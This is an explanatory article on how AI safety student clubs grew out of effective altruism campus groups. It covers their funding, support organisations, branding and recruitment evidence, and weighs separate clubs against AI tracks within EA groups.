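# Separate AI safety student groups or AI tracks within effective altruism groups

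## How AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism groups

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. EA student groups introduced many undergraduates to the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous on a very large scale. Since about 2022, some of those students have founded clubs that focus only on AI safety, which is technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The two kinds of group often share a campus and sometimes share organisers. Organisers disagree about how closely the groups should be tied.

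### Effective altruism on campus

*Effective Altruism*, a 2026 AFP explainer published by The Standard, traces the movement's ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued in 1972 that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is also right to give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which analyses how effective charities are. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI.

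Effective altruists try to compare whole problem areas before looking for a charity or a job, asking where an extra person or dollar would achieve most. They call this cause prioritisation, and it explains why they work on such an odd mix of causes. Most people who want to do good start with a cause they already care about.

An EA group is a student group that introduces effective altruism and covers several causes. Its main activity each term is usually an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly small-group readings and discussions that students apply to join. By 2022 about 50 university EA groups had used such a course to get started. A group might also hold weekly dinners, invite speakers, give away books and talk with members one to one about their careers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who called for volunteers to host gatherings in *College EA Meetups Everywhere* (2026), describes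 the groups as ranging from social clubs to serious organisations, with most being both. The groups have to recruit every autumn because their most experienced members graduate.

AI became a leading cause in these groups through a three-step argument. The first step was longtermism, the view that the interests of future people should weigh heavily in present decisions. On that view, an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is far worse than a disaster from which people recover. The second was that AI systems trained to pursue an objective often find unwanted ways of meeting it, and the harm from such failures could grow with the systems' abilities. The third was that in 2022 large companies were building ever more general systems while few people worked on making them safe, so one more capable researcher could make a noticeable difference.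 Universities were an obvious place to find such researchers, since students are still choosing careers and most of them had never heard of the problem.

EA's social makeup also played a part. The Standard points to the overlap between EA and rationalism, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Madrid, told AFP that a movement so attached to data appealed more easily to engineers and software developers than to humanities graduates. EA groups were therefore already likely to include students who could imagine themselves working on AI.

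### From reading group to club

EA groups gained a practical way to teach AI safety in January 2021, when Richard Ngo, later an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) For a semester, four to six participants met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. The course started with an introduction to machine learning, then covered existential risk, technical topics such as how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and finally careers. Anyone who had run an EA introductory fellowship already knew how to run this course. It came with a facilitator's guide, and organisers without the time or knowledge to run it could send their students to an online version run by the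 EA group in Cambridge, England.

In one semester of 2022, student groups at nine institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, MIT, Harvard and Stanford, ran the alignment version of the course. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Georgia Tech's EA group, barely a year old, had more than 35 people in the programme, and its organisers were considering starting a separate AI safety club before the next school year. EA Oxford had just started a dedicated club with a series of guest speakers, and EA MIT had also started one.

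These were still exceptions. One organiser counted more than 80 EA university groups worldwide in 2022, of which only about 16 had significant AI safety activities. By November, the same organiser put that number at about 30. Nearly all the groups on the first list had an EA name, so AI safety organising that year usually took the form of an AI track, meaning AI safety programming, such as a reading group, that an EA group runs under its own name. Separate AI safety groups, which focused on AI safety and had their own names, were newer.

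One organiser argued against AI safety clubs in 2022 on the grounds that fewer than one in a hundred members could expect a job in the field. The organiser cited hiring rounds at the AI company Anthropic and the research organisation Redwood Research, which had drawn about a hundred applicants for each technical post. The organiser argued that a community is hard to sustain on those odds, and that organisers would do better to leave community building and recruit directly for AI safety jobs. An organiser from Georgia Tech replied that the advertisements had listed hardly any firm requirements, so the low acceptance rate was a poor guide to a qualified student's chances, and that ordinary AI clubs flourish although good AI jobs are also scarce.

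The Georgia Tech group's later results partly test this. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members found AI safety roles that academic year. Fifteen people would be one per cent of a club of 1,500, so the early estimate looks too pessimistic, at least for this group. But the organisers call the year an outlier, a "role" need not be a permanent job, and some of these students might have entered the field without a club.

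The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST, now AISST), announced in 2022, became one of the examples that organisers cite most often. After about three months it had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. They met over dinner on Monday evenings and spent roughly half of each two-hour meeting silently reading research papers before discussing them, so everyone had done the reading without any homework. The organisers admitted people who were considering a career in alignment, whatever their technical background, and focused the website and meetings on research more than on general discussion of existential risk. They wanted a more focused mission than existing EA outreach had, and room for members with other motives.

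HAIST followed a semester of outreach about existential risk, which included reading groups, weekly dinners and free copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on the subject. The founders then wrote individually to people they knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The founders credited the earlier outreach with a large part of their success. This is their own account of a single group, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating HAIST as proof that a new club doesn't need an older group to draw on.

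Stanford followed soon after with a different design. In *The Tree of Life*, Mukobi planned to approach a wide range of students and then funnel the most promising into a core group. By the time Stanford AI Alignment finished its first academic year in June 2023, it differed considerably from that plan.

EA grew steadily until 2022, when the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX badly damaged it, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a public face of the movement. The clubs at Oxford, MIT and Harvard already existed when FTX failed that November, so a wish to escape the scandal cannot explain why the first AI safety groups took separate names, though it may well have encouraged later groups to do so.

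### How many groups there are

According to a guide that drew on input from the organisers of 13 AI safety groups, there were about 70 such groups worldwide in 2024, up from nearly zero a few years before, and many had spun out of EA groups and recently become more independent. Kairos, an organisation founded that year, took over the support of AI safety groups from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups. It later took over the funding of AI safety groups from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of both kinds of group.

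Most later figures come from Kairos. Early in 2025 Kairos described a network of about 50 groups, fewer than the guide had counted the year before. The most likely explanation is that the two counted different things, since a group need not belong to a network. By autumn 2025 Kairos was describing growth "from a few dozen to nearly 100" groups. Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement with a deadline in September 2026, also gives a figure of nearly 100, so either growth had levelled off or the figure had not been updated.

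A narrower but firmer figure comes from the Pathfinder Fellowship, through which Kairos gives organisers money and mentors. In autumn 2025 it had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. The programme has kept growing, and Kairos (2026) reports over 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when the programme began. One group may have several organisers, so the number of groups may be smaller.

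About a hundred groups is still thin coverage. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, which two former group founders published in July 2026 to find students willing to start new ones, counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. It listed the University of Pennsylvania as having no group, though Penn once had one. Hazem and galchen2 (2026), in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, explain that the old group was quite active until late 2024, and that they were trying to recover its email account and its page in the university's club directory. Student groups lapse when two or three key people graduate, which is another difficulty with counting because a running total can easily miss it.

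AI safety groups that thrive have kept the format of EA groups almost unchanged. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* described one Yale club in autumn 2025 with about 400 students on its mailing list and 100 active members. The club chose 25 students from a much larger number of applicants for an eight-week fellowship on safety and catastrophic risk, and it also ran paper-reading groups and dinners.

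EA still has a wide presence on campuses. *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, which Alexander published in 2026, listed 79 university meetups in 15 countries. This figure is not comparable to the 80 or so EA groups of 2022, because Alexander had invited AI safety groups and unaffiliated individuals to host meetups where no EA group existed, and existing EA groups did not have to take part. For the same reasons, the list is not enough to determine whether EA groups or AI safety groups are now more common.

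### An AI track or a separate club

The two main options for students who want to organise AI safety work are therefore to run an AI track inside an EA group or to found an AI safety group. In 2022, at least one early promoter of such work thought that a separate name would help with publicity, since "effective altruism" means nothing to the average computer science student, but that the choice would not matter much overall. Organisers have since raised more points of disagreement about it.

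The choice between a separate AI safety club and an AI track within an EA group depends mainly on four considerations. A club with AI in its name may attract technically skilled students who would ignore an EA group. It may also protect AI safety's reputation from negative opinions of effective altruism. However, students who start in an AI safety club may never compare AI safety with other causes, which an EA group would have given them the chance to do. If EA organisers set up a club under another name, they also have to decide how openly to tell members about the connection.

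Two companion posts in June 2023 shaped the debate. Kuhan Jeyapragasan wrote the one in favour of AI safety groups. He had earlier run Stanford's EA student group and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and had spent the previous year helping to set up and run MIT's AI safety group, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. He had also helped with HAIST's programming. He therefore had experience with both kinds of group, but he was assessing a kind he had just helped to build.

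Jessica McCurdy's *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (2023) was the more cautious post about AI safety (AIS) groups. McCurdy worked on CEA's University Groups Team. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been Up To* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023) describes the team's work as mentoring and training student organisers, with over 100 people in each of two rounds of its programmes. Her job let her see groups on many campuses, but it also tied her professionally to the older model. The post began as notes for a meeting of group organisers, and she warned that some of its claims were unsubstantiated. She deliberately concentrated on reasons someone might not start an AI safety group, because Jeyapragasan's post was more favourable to them. She was confused about the choice herself, and thought both kinds of work could be very valuable.

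Jeyapragasan and McCurdy both took AI safety seriously as a possible top priority, and disagreed mostly about which kind of group would do more for it. Jeyapragasan assumed that reducing existential risk from AI is probably the most effective way to do good. McCurdy wrote for readers who find it plausible that AI safety is the most important problem, and did not argue that it is. A student who puts global health or animal welfare first would have to start with whether AI safety deserves priority.

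## What it means for a group to be separate

An AI safety club can have its own name but share almost everything else with the EA group on the same campus. Organisers who call a group "separate" may mean that it has its own name and publicity, such as posters, a website and a stall at the activities fair. They may also mean that it has its own curriculum, its own organisers and members, or its own social life, including dinners, retreats and friendships. The club may also have a different funder from the EA group, and its organisers may get training and advice from a different support organisation.

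A club can cut any of these ties and keep the others. An EA group can advertise a course on AI safety and barely mention itself, so that a participant finishes the course without thinking of it as EA. Two clubs can also have the same funder but no organisers in common, or the same president but different funders.

McCurdy described the choice as a continuum from "pure EA" to pure AI safety and asked organisers where on it they wanted to be. She suggested that they weigh their personal fit, the track records of the two kinds of group, the value of keeping options open, and the risks. This is a sensible way for a student to decide how to spend their free time, but it works less well as a description of a club. A student who spends all of that time on an AI safety club is at the AI safety end of the continuum even if every member of the club came from the EA group's dinners.

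### Three arrangements

Most campuses with AI safety activities have something close to one of three arrangements. The table shows the usual form of each, though groups often differ from it in at least one row.

| | AI track | Sister club | Independent club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and publicity | The EA group's | Its own | Its own |
| Curriculum | An AI safety course alongside other EA courses | AI safety | AI safety |
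| Organisers | The EA group's | Some work for both groups | Its own |
| Members | EA members and people who come only for the course | Overlap with the EA group | Mostly its own |
| Social life | The EA group's dinners and retreats | Partly shared | Its own |
| Funding since 2025 | CEA | Usually Kairos | Usually Kairos |
| Training and advice | CEA | Kairos, and CEA for the EA group | Kairos |

An AI track is the easiest to start because the EA group already has a mailing list, a budget and people who know how to lead a discussion, and nobody has to register a new club. But next year's committee may care more about animal welfare and drop the AI course. Georgia Tech had a track in 2022 and now has a separate AI safety club.

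A sister club has its own name and mailing list, but some of its organisers also help run the EA group or came from it, and the two groups send students to each other. In 2023, McCurdy's rough guess was that an arrangement like this would be good for the next year or two. She wanted the 5 to 15 best universities for AI to have well-developed AI safety groups, with people working on them part-time or full-time. These universities would also have EA groups that focused on comparing causes, and AI safety students would keep in touch with those groups in case their priorities changed. Joint events help students keep in touch, but they also make the connection between the groups more visible to outsiders.

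An independent club shares no organisers with an EA group, and there may be no EA group on campus. Chin and Rodskog, who lead the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, look for founders of new clubs on LinkedIn, Reddit, Discord and elsewhere. In a short introductory call, they assess a candidate's commitment to the mission, knowledge of AI safety, initiative and free time. Experience in EA is not one of the criteria, so a club that starts this way could have no local connection with the movement. However, Kairos funds the initiative, and the founders are meant to apply to Kairos for support once they have a plan.

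### A club that never mentions effective altruism

Suppose a club calls itself an AI safety society and never mentions effective altruism (EA). Its president learned about AI risk in an EA fellowship, people in the movement wrote most of its readings, and its funder also supports EA groups. It is not obvious whether this club is separate.

In *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (CB is short for community building), Jeyapragasan (2023) expected this sort of overlap because effective altruists do much of the organising and write much of the material. Members would therefore meet effective altruists anyway, and some would come to sympathise with their ideas. He counted this in favour of AI safety groups, because their members could pick up useful parts of EA without the label.

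His own MIT group, MAIA, had several of these ties. Its money came from Open Philanthropy through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, as did the Harvard group's. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many Open Philanthropy grants. Its grant notice *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) lists $550,000 in November 2023 for AI safety education and outreach to Harvard students. According to Good Ventures, MAIA was awarded $612,470 the next month for operating costs and office space. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $1,170,000 for the two groups' operating costs, in a grant that Good Ventures dates to October 2024.

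These grants total about $2.3 million in under a year. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* (2022), which supported organisers of both EA and AI safety groups at many universities, came to about $6.8 million over the three years to 2024. Harvard and MIT are therefore poor guides to what a club with a new name and an ordinary student budget can do.

One way to settle the hard case is to ask which of the club's ties to EA its organisers could change themselves. They can easily replace any reading, whoever wrote it, and a president who took an EA fellowship has no obligation to the EA group. But a large grant is hard to replace, and a club that loses one may also lose its office and staff. The imaginary club is therefore separate in its name and day-to-day running, but financially dependent on a funder it shares with EA.

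A group connected to EA still counts as an AI safety group. Its organisers would mislead students if they denied the connection, but it is harder to say how much they should disclose about their funding without being asked.

### What each argument depends on

The argument about reaching technical students depends mostly on the name. Jeyapragasan claimed that outreach under an AI alignment label attracts more technical students, and an EA group can use that label on posters for its AI track. The track would lose this advantage only if students looked up the host and changed their minds. The argument about reputation also depends partly on the name, but a sceptical professor can look for EA ties in a club's grants or its president's history.

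Other arguments don't depend on the club's name. Students compare AI safety with other causes if they read about those causes and talk to people who work on them. An AI safety club could set aside a week for this, which an EA group could neglect. Jeyapragasan also argued that running an AI safety club pushes organisers to learn the subject properly, which helps them engage graduate students and professors and later move into research themselves. Whether this happens depends on the organisers and the curriculum. An AI safety club's effect on the EA group depends largely on whether both need the same few capable people.

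One argument for a different name concerns spending. Jeyapragasan favoured some kinds of spending that look odd at a university, such as salaries for organisers, rented offices and workshops at large venues. He thought people would accept some of this more readily if it weren't done in the name of altruism. Open Philanthropy was apparently less confident that a different name would help. In late 2024 it decided to stop paying undergraduate organisers of both kinds of group. It said that other student clubs rarely pay their organisers, and that organisers who already have unconventional ideas to explain would be better off not having to defend their pay as well. It called the decision difficult because it thought the stipends were useful.

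### How support for the two kinds of group came apart

In 2022 both kinds of group still depended on the same organisations. CEA closed a programme that had paid organisers at selected universities and directed the organisers to new fellowships at Open Philanthropy. CEA kept providing mentors through its Organizer Support Program, and by the end of 2023 it had tried providing them to AI safety organisers for two semesters.

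CEA then hired Agustín Covarrubias to build something more specialised. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, Covarrubias (2023) planned a project that CEA would incubate and spin off within six months. His reasons were mostly practical. AI safety organisers needed technical training, their own communication strategies and advice that kept up with a fast-changing field, and the public associated CEA's programme with EA groups. He wanted a separate brand, especially to attract organisers from outside EA, but thought the brand might matter less if the project set a very high standard for new organisers. He planned to adapt material from CEA's resource centre for EA groups, so the new project would start with a good deal of EA experience.

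In spring 2024 CEA looked for a second co-founder. It now hoped to complete the spin-off within four months, but it could not guarantee funding and did not expect an answer until mid-July. CEA said that AI safety groups had mostly copied EA groups, and that there were early signs that some of the methods did not transfer well. An independent organisation could try different ones. CEA also thought that the project would reach a wider audience outside CEA, because AI safety groups are "not inherently linked to EA".

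Kairos began in mid-2024, close to the original schedule, took over the mentoring programme and renamed it the Fieldbuilder Support Program. It matched organisers with mentors for an initial three weeks, after which most continued for the whole semester. Kairos also adopted the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. In early 2025 it still had only two employees. Open Philanthropy supported this work too, with a grant of $886,285 described in its *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*.

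Funding for the groups themselves split in two stages. At the end of 2024 Open Philanthropy handed the funding of EA groups to CEA, where McCurdy was by then head of groups, and kept funding AI safety groups itself. It said that student groups take a lot of staff time to fund well, and that CEA already knew the organisers through its mentoring and retreats. Neither reason concerns whether AI safety should keep its distance from EA, and Open Philanthropy said its view of the value of student groups had not changed.

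The split created funding differences between the groups. In *What do Open Philanthropy's recent changes mean for ...*, CEA (2024) told EA organisers that it would pay for things like snacks, retreats and banners, but with set amounts for particular expenses, whereas Open Philanthropy's money had been flexible. CEA had no system for paying part-time organisers and was still considering whether to set one up, while Open Philanthropy remained willing to pay graduate students who organised AI safety groups. A graduate student who needed the income therefore had a financial reason to choose an AI safety group over an EA group, regardless of the merits of each.

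In summer 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said there had been no clear candidate to take them on earlier, and that it expected Kairos to give organisers more active support. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship, whose first applications closed on 6 August, according to the *Pathfinder Fellowship* listing on an EA website. A group first received $500, then longer-term funding based on a budget its organisers drafted with their mentors. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the same level as before. Most groups would get a card with a spending limit through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that acts as their legal sponsor.

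Pathfinder accepts only groups that focus on AI safety or policy, and Kairos tells EA groups to apply to CEA. In the call for the late 2025 round, Topaz included AI security and AI welfare in that focus. Fellows had to lead or plan to found such a group and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. These conditions do not exclude someone who also runs an EA group, so the organisers of two sister clubs could get help from both Kairos and CEA. An AI track seems ineligible, since the group applying would be an EA group. Students who want Kairos' money and mentors therefore have a practical reason to found a separate club, even if they would otherwise be happy with a track.

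By autumn 2025, Kairos said it had given groups more than $1.4 million in grants. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million in funding over two years from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It had grown from three employees in January to 12 and aimed to have 18 by the end of the year.

Kairos gave two main reasons for expanding. Interest in AI safety had risen sharply, and Kairos estimated that its most promising participants, a select minority, were starting to have an impact after roughly five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The $50 million also has to cover SPAR, workshops on AI safety and biosecurity, and an incubator for new organisations, so most of it may not go to student clubs. Kairos plans to support the clubs with a dedicated team, regional organisers who each serve several groups, and more help with starting groups at top universities.

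### What the two kinds of group still share

A student can now found an AI safety club, find a mentor and get a budget without dealing with any organisation that has "effective altruism" in its name. Kairos does not mention effective altruism on the public page for its *Pathfinder Fellowship*. But the money still comes largely from one funder. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) lists both CEA and university groups among the grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025. Kairos thanked the same team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans.

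EA money helps pay for AI safety groups, but Open Philanthropy also supported CEA's work with EA groups because of its interest in catastrophic risks. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023) lists a grant of $710,042 for CEA's Groups team in October 2023, two months before Covarrubias wrote his plan, and Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) lists another $322,536 in September 2024. Both grants came from the programme for building a community around global catastrophic risks. An EA group that spends most of its time on global health may therefore still receive support partly because a funder is concerned about AI.

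CEA and Kairos can now make different decisions about which groups to fund and whether to pay organisers, but they are less protected against a change of mind at Coefficient Giving. For example, one team's decision to end undergraduate stipends affected EA and AI safety organisers at the same time.

The two kinds of group also still recruit from some of the same places. In July 2026 the *Opportunities Board* on an EA website was still advertising Pathfinder. Chin and Rodskog list EA conferences among the ways students learn that such support exists. Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*, the form for experienced organisers who want money without a mentor, requires applicants to say whether they have taken part in earlier programmes, including CEA's. Kairos has also hired former CEA and Open Philanthropy staff.

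These personal connections may weaken. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through EA before 2023, and that people now more commonly encounter AI safety directly. If so, each new class of organisers will have fewer ties to EA, and the shared funder may become the main connection between the two kinds of group.

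## Whether a separate name reaches more students with technical skills

Jeyapragasan's first reason for preferring AI safety groups was that they recruit better. Most technical AI safety research uses machine learning, in which computers learn from data, and students who are good at it have many other clubs to choose from. If these students ignore anything called effective altruism, an EA group could run an excellent AI course without reaching the students best prepared to take it.

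The full argument makes four claims:

1. Students who are good at machine learning mostly pass over programmes with an EA name.
2. More of them apply when the programme has a technical AI safety name.
3. A reasonable share of those who apply go on to useful work in AI safety.
4. Many of them would not have done that work without the club.

Organisers can count applications within weeks of the activities fair, so they have a good deal of evidence about the first two claims. Careers take years to observe, and nobody observes what a student would have done without the club, so there is very little evidence about that.

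### Applications at MIT and Harvard

Jeyapragasan says in *AI safety field building vs EA CB* that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programmes over the previous year, with similar outreach. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions, such as the science olympiads, or done significant research took part in the AI safety activities, while very few such students took part in the EA ones. He thought the pattern roughly held at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios.

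This evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledged. He gave no counts, so the ratio could reflect 50 applications against 10 or 500 against 100. He also did not say whether "similar" outreach meant similar hours, numbers of posters or email lists.

A bigger problem for a student choosing between an AI track and a separate club is that the ratio compares an AI safety course under an AI safety name with an EA course under an EA name, so both the subject and the name differ. The ratio could have been the same if one EA group had run both courses, because students may have preferred reading about neural networks to reading about charities. A useful test would compare the same AI safety course under two names, but nobody at MIT did this.

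A commenter from Carnegie Mellon told Jeyapragasan that AI safety had attracted a lot of interest there too, and that few people came to both AI safety and EA events. If that is typical, an AI safety programme mostly adds new people and takes few from the EA group. An organiser still can't tell from this whether the programme needs its own name.

*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, written by the organisers of HAIST and MAIA in late 2022, gives more detailed numbers. In three months they had grown from about 15 students reading papers together to two large clubs. Their introductory fellowship drew over 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly groups. When the organisers wrote, about 60 were still attending, a little under half of those enrolled. They included graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics and computer science.

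The organisers had deliberately put technical interest ahead of altruism. They described alignment as an unusual and interesting technical problem that was also extremely important. They advertised on the mailing lists and chat channels of advanced computer science and mathematics courses, adapted the wording for each audience, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They thought this approach had worked and that other groups should copy it.

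Some evidence from the course supports them. Many participants said their favourite part was recent research on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network. That material only came in weeks seven and eight, after many participants had dropped out, and the organisers planned to bring technical topics forward. An organiser at the University of Southern California (USC) replied that students there had also preferred the more technical of two sets of materials, especially the coding exercises. But many of that club's members were still not convinced that advanced AI threatened humanity's survival.

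The clubs on the two campuses used the same pitch and much the same curriculum, yet MIT's lost a significantly larger share of its participants. The organisers were unsure why, but they suspected the later start, the lack of an office, fewer groups of friends joining together, and a particular dislike of reading groups at MIT. Both clubs had AI in their names, so the name cannot explain the difference.

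### What a technical audience looks for

Organisers rarely find out why a student did not apply, because someone who looks at a club's website and closes it does not write to explain. Covarrubias argues in *Branding AI Safety Groups* that groups lose talented people this way without noticing. He describes four common ways for a group to present itself.

| Strategy | Typical signals | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
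| Technical | Dark colours, typefaces that look like computer code, a clever or playful tone | Puts off almost everyone else, and can appeal more to men than to women |
| Institutional | Light colours, neutral language, credentials and well-known partners | Carries little energy, and appeals less to strictly technical students |
| Impact | Warm colours, a friendly tone, emphasis on the problem or on fairness | Can put off people who don't yet think the problem is serious, and can make the group look less technically able |
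| Broad appeal | A professional look and a strong message, mixing technical and institutional elements | Not specific to any audience |

He gives Georgia Tech's club as an example of the technical strategy and says AI safety fellowships run by EA groups often use the impact strategy. A group can also combine strategies by giving its technical and policy courses separate pages.

Covarrubias gives an example in which a large EA city group starts an AI safety subgroup and advertises a technical fellowship to the public. Only a few people apply, and all of them already belong to the EA group. He thinks the publicity contained nothing that would appeal to a technical audience, and that EA's involvement did not seem to be what kept technical people away. He says his examples are only loosely inspired by real experiences, so this one is better as an illustration than as evidence.

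If his explanation is right, the EA group can easily fix the problem without founding a club. It can rewrite the page to list the papers participants will read, what they will build and who will teach them.

However, the same guide mentions a big jump in applications at groups that switched from EA-focused to AI-safety-focused branding. This is closer to the comparison organisers need, because the name changes while the group stays the same, but it would be more convincing if the guide gave numbers. A group that changes its name probably also redesigns its website and advertises more that term, and public interest in AI may have grown in the meantime. When a reader asked for data, Covarrubias replied that groups had not been good at collecting any. He had relied on organisers' anecdotes, general marketing knowledge and his own experience running a group, and he wanted groups to try controlled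 tests of different advertisements.

Such a test would not be hard on a campus that already has sister clubs. The clubs could run one course together and email invitations to students in the computer science department, sending a random half from the EA group and the other half from the AI safety group. A few dozen applicants would probably be enough to detect a difference as large as fivefold.

Entry requirements also affect who applies. On its course page, *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, AISST (formerly HAIST) says participants should already know the basics of deep neural networks and of the main methods for training them. The course covers technical AI safety but not governance. A group with almost any name will get a technically skilled class if it sets a requirement like this, and an EA group could do so for its AI track.

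### Staff, effort and timing

The Harvard and MIT clubs had many advantages besides a good name. More than a dozen organisers each contributed over ten hours a week, and several gave the clubs most of their working time. All but one of the reading group leaders had done research on the topic, and most were doctoral students. The Harvard club had a well-located office. The clubs also held two retreats, attended by 85 different people, including guests from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, the organisers counted most of these advantages among the reasons for their success and warned that smaller groups would not have the same capacity.

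Having paid organisers would not necessarily have given either kind of group an advantage. The fellowship in Bergal's *Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer* was open to both AI safety and EA groups, so an EA group at the same university could also have had paid organisers. Jeyapragasan does not report how many hours the organisers of MIT's EA group worked that year, or how experienced they were.

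Judging by their own figures, EA groups may be able to attract more applicants through extra effort, without changing their name. In 2024 CEA gave extra support to a set of EA groups at universities such as Harvard, Yale, Stanford and MIT. The organisers got mentors from the summer onwards, a planning retreat in August and a workshop. That autumn, the groups received an average of 32 applications each for their introductory fellowships, up from 14 the year before. However, CEA did not have complete figures for the earlier year, and the groups may have been recovering from an unusually bad one.

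That average of 32 is still well below the average for the AI safety clubs at Harvard and MIT, which together had over 230 applicants in autumn 2022, or about 115 each. The comparison is crude because it mixes different years and sets of universities, but it suggests that better support for EA groups would close only part of the gap.

Applications can vary widely within a single group. After Brown University's EA group began to publicise its introductory fellowship heavily, it received 89 applications in the summer, 31 in the autumn and 47 in the spring. The highest total was nearly three times the lowest, although the group advertised under the same name each time. The group traced 38 per cent of its applications to a daily email that goes to all Brown students and another 20 per cent to the activities fair. A threefold difference between two clubs could therefore come from when and where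 they advertised. A fivefold difference is harder to explain this way, though outreach that was only roughly similar might account for some of it.

Growing public interest in AI may also explain the figures, though it explains recent ones better than the earliest. The Harvard and MIT fellowship had already been running for weeks when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Digital Watch's *Yale students explore AI through clubs and fellowships* describes a surge of membership in 2025 across three Yale clubs, only one of which focuses on long-term risks and safety. The longest mailing list it mentions belonged to the club for general technical projects. AI now attracts students whether or not a club talks about safety, so an EA group that puts AI on its posters should benefit too.

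Generalising from the universities in these examples is also risky, because few campuses have two dozen olympiad medallists and student researchers to recruit. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li of CEA summarised a survey of AI safety experts, in which 19 of the 54 people invited replied. A majority agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, but respondents were uncertain about the top 100. The respondents were mostly people experienced CEA staff knew, and they answered quickly. Their uncertainty about the wider set of universities was reasonable, since hardly anyone had tried separate groups there.

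### What technical students want from a club

An organiser who had handled publicity for Columbia's EA group argued in 2022 that a club has to offer talented students something they value. One of the group's posters invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. It brought in applicants, but not the talented machine-learning students the group wanted. The organiser's explanation was that ambitious students want career capital, meaning skills, contacts and achievements that help them get good jobs, and a discussion group provides little of it.

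The organiser's model was a machine-learning club at Berkeley with neither effective altruism nor AI safety in its name. It had about 50 members, who worked around 15 hours a week without pay, and it accepted about 7 per cent of applicants. Its projects often led to published papers, and good students joined partly to work with other good students.

If the organiser was right, an AI safety club that offers only weekly discussions will disappoint the same students, and an EA group that offers supervised research could attract them.

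However, an EA group may struggle to make that offer. Research projects need mentors and organisers who know the field, and a committee that also runs events on global health has less time to find them. A separate club may therefore recruit better more because it specialises than because of its name.

The prospect of career capital can attract technical students without keeping them involved. The USC club included many technical projects in its course and drew 30 students with strong machine-learning backgrounds in its first semester. By July 2026, Chin and Rodskog listed USC among the universities without an AI safety group, so that early success apparently did not last. At Georgia Tech, Khire and colleagues closed a programme in which students worked through demanding technical material with occasional mentoring. Only two of its roughly 40 participants still work with the club.

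Organisers in Oxford put research projects after the introductory course because an open call for projects would have done little to identify students who cared about safety. Many machine-learning students want research experience whether or not they care about safety.

McCurdy doubted that an undergraduate social club was the right tool at all. She started from the people AI safety seemed to need, such as theorists and senior researchers, and asked how to find them, which led her to talent searches and recruitment from doctoral programmes. She thought clubs like HAIST and MAIA might be exceptions, and that a lot depended on how well an organiser could run a research programme.

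### From applications to careers

A club's long-term yield is the number of extra people it brings into AI safety. It can be written as

yield = A × e × c

where A is the number of applicants, e is the share of them who enter the field, and c is the share of those entrants who would not have entered it anyway. The last term turns a count of successful members into a counterfactual effect, the difference the group makes.

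If e × c is one fifth as large, it cancels out a fivefold lead in applicants. The numbers in this table are illustrative, apart from the fivefold ratio.

| Programme | Applicants | Share who enter the field | Share of entrants who would not have entered anyway | Extra people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA fellowship | 40 | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| AI safety club, weaker on both shares | 200 | 5% | 20% | 2 |
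| AI safety club, weaker only on the last share | 200 | 10% | 20% | 4 |
| AI safety club, equal on both shares | 200 | 10% | 50% | 10 |

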